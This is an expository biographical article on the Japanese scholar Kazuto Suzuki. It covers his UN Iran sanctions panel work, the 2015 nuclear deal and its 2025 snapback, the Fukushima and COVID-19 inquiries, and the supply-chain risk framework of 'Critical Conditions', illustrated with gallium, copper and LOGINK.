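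The Panel was also short of money. It could not hire research assistants to search the press in other languages, and it had no regular access to laboratories. Members relied on governments or their own friends and contacts for technical analysis, and sometimes asked groups of bankers on LinkedIn about financial questions. One state refused to meet them, and several others delayed so long that it amounted to a refusal. The members did not dare to name these states in their reports because they expected too little support from the committee.

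Both accounts can be true, because the experts did not take orders from their governments but needed them to supply information and allow the Panel's reports to be published. The need for consensus also let any member hold out for weaker wording. The two final reports contain a few notes, each recording one unnamed member's disagreement with a passage, so the Panel sometimes preserved its consensus by recording an exception.

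In July 2013, a few months before Suzuki arrived, the committee's chair told a UN Security Council briefing that the Panel had unanimously found that Iranian missile launches broke resolution 1929, but some governments on the committee still would not accept the finding.

### The 2015 deal and resolution 2231

The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to Suzuki's slides, it aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Iran would cut its enrichment centrifuges from about 20,000 to 5,060 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300. It would also redesign the Arak reactor to make extracting plutonium harder.

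The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which would replace the earlier sanctions resolutions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments. They confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the UN disbanded the Panel the same day.

Suzuki saw weaknesses in resolution 2231. The old text on missiles used the words "Iran shall not", whereas the new one only "called upon" Iran to refrain. The new text also covered only missiles designed to be capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran tested missiles in October and November 2015 and argued that it had not designed them for that purpose. Suzuki concluded that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal but paying little attention to the resolution. He also thought that the Council could not realistically supervise missile and arms sales without a panel of experts.

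The resolution included a "snapback" clause to restore the old sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Any country still in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that resolution, so Russia and China could not use theirs to protect Iran, as they could when the Council voted on new sanctions.

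Companies still had to be careful after the deal. The United States lifted many of its secondary sanctions but still forbade most payments with Iran through American banks, and Suzuki noted that European companies were therefore settling in euros. He also warned that funds belonging to the Revolutionary Guards held shares in many Iranian businesses, so an apparently ordinary partner might have links to people under sanctions.

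### War and snapback in 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment well beyond the agreed limits. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites. The United States joined the bombing before a ceasefire on 24 June.

Suzuki discussed the war that summer with Satoshi Ikeuchi and Yūichi Hosoya in *「12日戦争」が示した新中東秩序* ("The New Middle Eastern Order Revealed by the 'Twelve-Day War'"), published in the journal *Gaikō* (2025). The journal's biographical note lists his Sussex doctorate, his post at the IOG and his time on the UN panel, which confirms that he is the same Suzuki.

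He argued that Israel attacked to obstruct talks between the United States and Iran, because it feared a settlement that left Iran some ability to enrich uranium. He considered the attack a pre-emptive strike that international law does not allow, and pointed out that international inspectors had seen no clear sign that Iran was building a weapon.

Suzuki traced the dispute to the assumption behind the 2015 deal that international supervision could stop Iran from building a bomb even if it kept some enrichment. Israel had never believed this. Iran wanted to remain able to build a weapon whenever it chose, and hoped this ability would deter an attack without the drawbacks of having a weapon. He thought this had worked to some extent until the two positions became irreconcilable.

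Writing in the same issue of *Gaikō*, Nobumasa Akiyama of Hitotsubashi University put more of the blame on Iran's strategy. He argued that Iran had exploited gaps in the inspection system to get close to a nuclear weapon, and that the resulting doubts about its intentions gave Israel and the United States a pretext to attack. His account explains better than Suzuki's why other governments found the strategy so hard to tolerate, though Suzuki's is better on why Iran thought it was safe.

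Suzuki doubted that bombing would resolve the Iranian nuclear issue. Some nuclear facilities had survived, Iran claimed to have hidden its enriched uranium, and the inspectors who could have checked had left the country. He also expected North Korea to conclude that it had been right to finish its own bomb, since the countries that were attacked had not finished theirs. He wanted Japan to maintain relations with both Iran and Israel, and perhaps to mediate between them.

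Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the clause was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. In his slides, Suzuki had expected governments to settle minor disagreements over Iran's purchases politically rather than resort to snapback. The 2025 dispute was about much larger matters, including Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors.

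Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions' return. This weakens the advantage Suzuki saw in UN sanctions, which is that they legally bind every state. He had named China as a possible substitute for Western trade, so the sanctions leave a large gap if China doesn't accept that they are in force.

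## Economic security work in Tokyo since 2020

Around the time he moved to Tokyo, Suzuki was writing about a pandemic and a nuclear accident. The Asia Pacific Initiative (API), a think tank chaired by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi, was running private inquiries into how Japanese institutions had handled both. The inquiries probably led to his joining the IOG, which he now leads, since the IOG's website still shows API's name beside that of the International House of Japan.

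### The COVID-19 and Fukushima inquiries

API launched its COVID-19 inquiry on 30 July 2020, when the government was not reviewing its own response. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, the chairman of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings, led a commission of four, with a working group of 19 experts. They questioned 83 people responsible for the government's response, including Shinzo Abe, who had just stepped down as prime minister, and his successor Yoshihide Suga, according to the news site Keguanjp. Kobayashi handed Suga the report on 8 October.

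Suzuki wrote the chapters on the prime minister's office and the health ministry, according to his University of Tokyo CV, so he was very probably one of the 19 experts. The commission concluded that the confused response had exposed Japan's weaknesses, and it asked the government to review how expert advisers should work in an emergency. Kobayashi put wider use of digital technology, such as online medical consultations, first among the reforms.

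The Fukushima inquiry was API's second, after one that its predecessor, the Rebuild Japan Initiative, carried out soon after the 2011 accident. The first inquiry's 2012 report called the accident a man-made disaster and blamed negligence at TEPCO, the plant's operator, and a cosy relationship between power companies and their regulator. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* dates the launch of the new inquiry to June 2019 and its results to February 2021. The new inquiry aimed to find out what Japan had learned in the decade after the accident.

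Suzuki wrote the introduction and the final chapter of the 2021 report. His CV lists no title for him in the inquiry, but since he wrote both chapters, he was probably more than a minor contributor. In 2022 he presented the findings to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. In his slides, he described the new review as a duty of those involved in the first inquiry, which suggests that he had worked on that one too.

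The introduction's title is a promise not to allow "the usual pattern", in which the government and others set up inquiries and reform institutions while memories of a disaster are fresh, but nobody later checks whether the reforms worked. Suzuki told the Atomic Energy Commission that Japan's new, independent nuclear regulator still behaved much like the old one. He said its inspectors concentrated on trivial specifications and things they could see, giving the public small reassurances but sacrificing safety in larger matters.

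Suzuki also complained that Japan had not introduced probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how likely accidents are and which failures contribute most to them. A plant can meet every written standard and still be vulnerable to a combination of failures that the standards don't cover. Without such estimates, he argued, the regulator and the power companies had no shared way to discuss how much uncertainty to accept. At TEPCO he found that managers still overrode technical judgements and put compliance ahead of varied safety equipment. Keguanjp quoted the report's criticism that Japan had been eager to remove the immediate causes of the accident but timid about the deeper ones.

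### The Institute of Geoeconomics and government advice

Suzuki has been director of the IOG since 2022. Besides economic security, the subject of his own research group, the institute's staff study diplomacy, defence, emerging technology and domestic politics. Their projects have covered the war in Ukraine, a possible conflict over Taiwan and the second Trump administration. For another project, researchers surveyed 100 Japanese companies about economic security. The institute's website has a members' area and a page inviting support, which suggests that memberships and donations fund at least some of its work.

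Suzuki edits and often writes for the institute's *Geoeconomic Briefing*, a series of short articles that API started before the IOG existed. The institute lists his articles on Western sanctions against Russia, Abe's legacy in geoeconomics and the changes facing the European Union. He also appears in discussions of current events, including elections in Japan and Australia. Much of this work is commentary for business people and officials, written more quickly and in less detail than his research on European space policy.

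He has held at least two other positions that connect him with people who make or apply economic security policy. His CV lists him as president of the Japan Association of International Security and Trade beside a publication from February 2024, so he led the association at about that time. According to his biography in *Critical Conditions*, he was a member of the Japanese government's Growth Strategy Council in May 2026 and served on many other advisory committees. His CV lists no government committees, so it does not show whether he helped prepare the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which created Japan's present economic security system.

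### Technology competition between the United States and China

Suzuki wrote about this competition before the Act passed. In 2020 he published a chapter on 5G mobile networks and security, and in 2021 another on Japan's economic security amid the US-China struggle for technological supremacy. In August 2023 he and Osamu Nishiwaki published an edited book, *Economic Security and Technological Superiority* (経済安全保障と技術優位), which opens with Suzuki's chapter on the same struggle.

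In October 2022, the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to align their rules with the American ones (Quah 2026, *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy*). Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and without the agreement they could have sold China what American companies no longer could. Suzuki opened a briefing on why the chip competition matters with the day the United States announced its controls. In another briefing, more than a year into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he argued that the G7 was important as a means of collective economic defence.

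In October 2023 Suzuki wrote a commentary for a Japanese book on the semiconductor business, asking whether TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, could protect Taiwan in an age of economic security. Many Taiwanese call TSMC the "sacred mountain that protects the nation", in the hope that other countries depend on it too much to let China attack. Those countries also worry about this dependence, because a war or blockade could cut off their chips.

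Suzuki wrote about the wider subject in *What Is Geoeconomics?* (地経学とは何か), which the University of Tokyo announced in September 2025. The subtitle is about strategic thinking for an age in which economies become weapons, a theme he had already developed in articles on the decline of the post-war order.

The most detailed account of technology competition that Suzuki has co-written is in *Critical Conditions* (Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki, 2026), which the Hoover Institution at Stanford University published in May 2026. Hugo Bromley is a historian at Cambridge, and Eyck Freymann directs Hoover's working group on cooperation among allies.

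They divide technological leadership into making discoveries, turning them into products that people use, and shaping the technical standards that others follow. A leading country doesn't have to manufacture everything itself, because patents and licences let one country design a product and another build it. Foreign users who have no good alternative find it hard to refuse updates, licence terms or access to their data. The leading country can then gather intelligence through its technology and use other countries' dependence to stay ahead.

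*Critical Conditions* mentions artificial intelligence only briefly and does not discuss the dangers of AI systems themselves. It cites AI as one of many technologies that some agency or think tank has labelled "critical". It also suggests that overworked officials could use AI to screen every proposed deal and search tens of thousands of products for hidden risks. People would then examine the cases marked "high" or "uncertain". This would save labour, but unless officials also checked a sample of the cases marked "low", nobody would review a dangerous dependency that the system had wrongly put there.

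### How the "Critical Conditions" framework works

Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki propose four steps for deciding which supply-chain risks to address first, written mainly for the United States but usable by any country. Governments now call so many goods and technologies critical that the label no longer helps them set priorities. The usual response is to look for chokepoints, stages in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them can cut others off. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki think officials also need to know things a map of chokepoints doesn't show, including how likely another government is to use one, what would happen next and how much it would cost to reduce the danger.

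1. **Map production and use.** Analysts find out where companies make a product, who owns them, and what materials, machines and patents they need. They also find out who buys it. Wide civilian use can make a military product safer, because a government can draw on civilian stocks in an emergency.
2. **Assess direct dependence.** This means reliance on a country that has both the ability and a reason to exploit its position. Analysts consider what a cut-off would cost that country and whether buyers could get the product through someone else.
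3. **Assess indirect dependence.** A friendly supplier may itself be open to coercion, political collapse or attacks on its shipping and cables.
4. **Judge how well markets could adapt.** Stocks, substitutes and new producers all reduce the damage. If a government has already tried to cut off supply, the results count for more than any forecast.

The steps can give conflicting results, as they do for gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. China produces 95 to 98 per cent of the world's basic gallium, as a by-product of aluminium refining, and about 90 per cent of the special resin used to extract it. Manufacturers need gallium for military radar, 5G networks and electric vehicle chargers. Gallium nitride, one of its compounds, has no near-term substitute in defence equipment. Gallium therefore rates high on the first step.

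China began to require export licences for gallium in August 2023, banned exports to the United States in December 2024, and then tightened controls on extraction technology and smuggling. These controls cost China almost nothing, since gallium is a minor by-product of a much larger industry.

The third step gives a low rating because the countries best placed to increase production are Japan, Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States. But producers outside China depend on Chinese resin.

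The rating for adaptation is medium. International prices rose by at least 150 per cent, but after nearly three years of restrictions there was no public evidence that American defence production had stopped. Buyers had used private stocks, Japanese supplies and shipments through third countries. These protections may not last, because China is closing the indirect routes and producers elsewhere have 30 to 50 per cent higher costs.

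Bromley and colleagues rate gallium as medium overall, and rising. They recommend a stockpile, more extraction in allied countries and research into a replacement for the resin, which they roughly estimate would together cost $280 million to $650 million. They would raise the rating to high if, for instance, defence companies reported delays, or if a trade suspension due to expire in November 2026 were not renewed.

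The other two examples are copper and LOGINK, a free platform for managing port logistics that China's transport ministry runs. In the table, a high score for adaptation lowers the overall rating.

| Case | Production and use | Direct dependence | Indirect dependence | Ability to adapt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | High | High | Low | Medium | Medium, rising |
| LOGINK | Medium to high | High | High | Low to medium | High |
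| Copper | Low | Low to medium | Low to medium | High | Low |

Copper gets a low rating even though China refines about half of the world's supply. Many countries mine it, users can recycle it or replace it with aluminium in some wiring, and China has to import the ore concentrate its smelters process. The only recommendations are to ease permits for mines, avoid tariffs on copper from allies and watch the market.

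*Critical Conditions* gives a less convincing reason for this calm when it treats China's excess smelting capacity as a weakness because it has driven processing fees down to zero. Low fees also hurt smelters in other countries, and if those close, China's share will grow. The paper acknowledges this trend but considers it too gradual to justify public money.

LOGINK is the hardest case to judge. It has agreements with more than 24 foreign ports and may reach half of the world's shipping capacity. China could use its data to see which route a restricted metal is taking to the United States, so dependence on the platform could make other dependencies worse. The recommended response is for allied governments to build a rival platform for $500 million to $1 billion, plus running costs.

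Yet China has repeatedly restricted gallium but has never used LOGINK for coercion. LOGINK therefore has the highest rating but the least evidence of harm, and the paper concedes that the cost of doing nothing is difficult to quantify. LOGINK's rating may still be right, because a state can collect shipping data without its victims noticing, but it depends much more on judgement about China's intentions than the gallium rating does.

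The Japanese version opens with a note that it isn't an exact translation because Suzuki added wording to make the meaning clearer. He added new oil fields and mines as examples of how having more producers can hold prices down. The examples would need to be reassessed for Japan, which produces gallium itself. According to the original, allies will not always agree on what is critical.

### Objections to the approach

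Economic security policy can easily be used to justify protecting companies from competition. A Hoover Institution paper on economic statecraft warns that intervention raises costs and reduces innovation, and that special interests can turn policies to their own purposes. The warning applies to anyone who wants governments to pay for safer supply chains, though it isn't directed at Suzuki.

Suzuki and his co-authors accept most of it. They note that companies seeking subsidies have good reason to exaggerate how critical their products are, while foreign suppliers have reason to play down the danger. They propose presuming that most dependencies deserve a low or medium rating, and keeping any intervention narrow and temporary.

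They also think national self-sufficiency is almost always a mistake. About a third of the world's economic output comes from countries that are neither formal allies nor adversaries of the United States, and buying from them is usually cheaper than moving production home. They cite American restrictions on Canadian steel and aluminium as an example of what to avoid. Washington adopted these on national security grounds because it worried about Chinese dumping.

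This method works well against crude protectionism but less well against lobbying. Assessing a supply chain takes detailed technical knowledge, much of it held by companies that would gain or lose from the result. The method also has no fixed rule for combining the four ratings, so the overall score is open to dispute. The main advantage of a shared method is that officials have to show their reasoning, so outsiders can see where a doubtful claim entered.

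Allies can also hurt one another with their policies. Quah describes how South Korea objected to American subsidies that favoured electric vehicles assembled in North America. It worked with Japan and the EU against the rules while lobbying for a loophole that would help its own manufacturers. *Critical Conditions* tells analysts to consider how allies will react, but its plan for LOGINK needs the United States, Japan and Europe to share a large cost for years. Even if a common method helped them agree on what is urgent, they would still have to decide how to divide that cost.

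Critics also doubt that economic pressure keeps working. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that governments keep measures in place while their targets adapt, as Russia did after 2014. It recommends that governments decide in advance what a measure should achieve and when to change it. Suzuki and his co-authors also argue that targets adapt. The same has happened with American chip controls, which pushed Chinese companies towards RISC-V.

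The gallium case study warns, citing rare earths, that adaptation can also reverse, because alternative supplies can collapse when a government lifts its controls and cheap exports return. This makes Japan's response to China in 2010 look less encouraging. New mines and factories may need public support long after the crisis that justified them, which is hard to reconcile with temporary intervention. The three case studies list no events that should lead governments to stop intervening, only ones that should lead them to do more.

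On 4 December 2026 the IOG, Suzuki's own institute, published *The Era of Economic Security Is Over* by Paul Nadeau, a visiting research fellow. The bulletin is part of Nadeau and Capistrano's regular series, the *IOG Economic Intelligence Report*, which covers new American and European rules and what they mean for Asia. The bulletin's title alone doesn't establish a disagreement with Suzuki, who had himself written of a shift from economic security to geoeconomics in May 2024.
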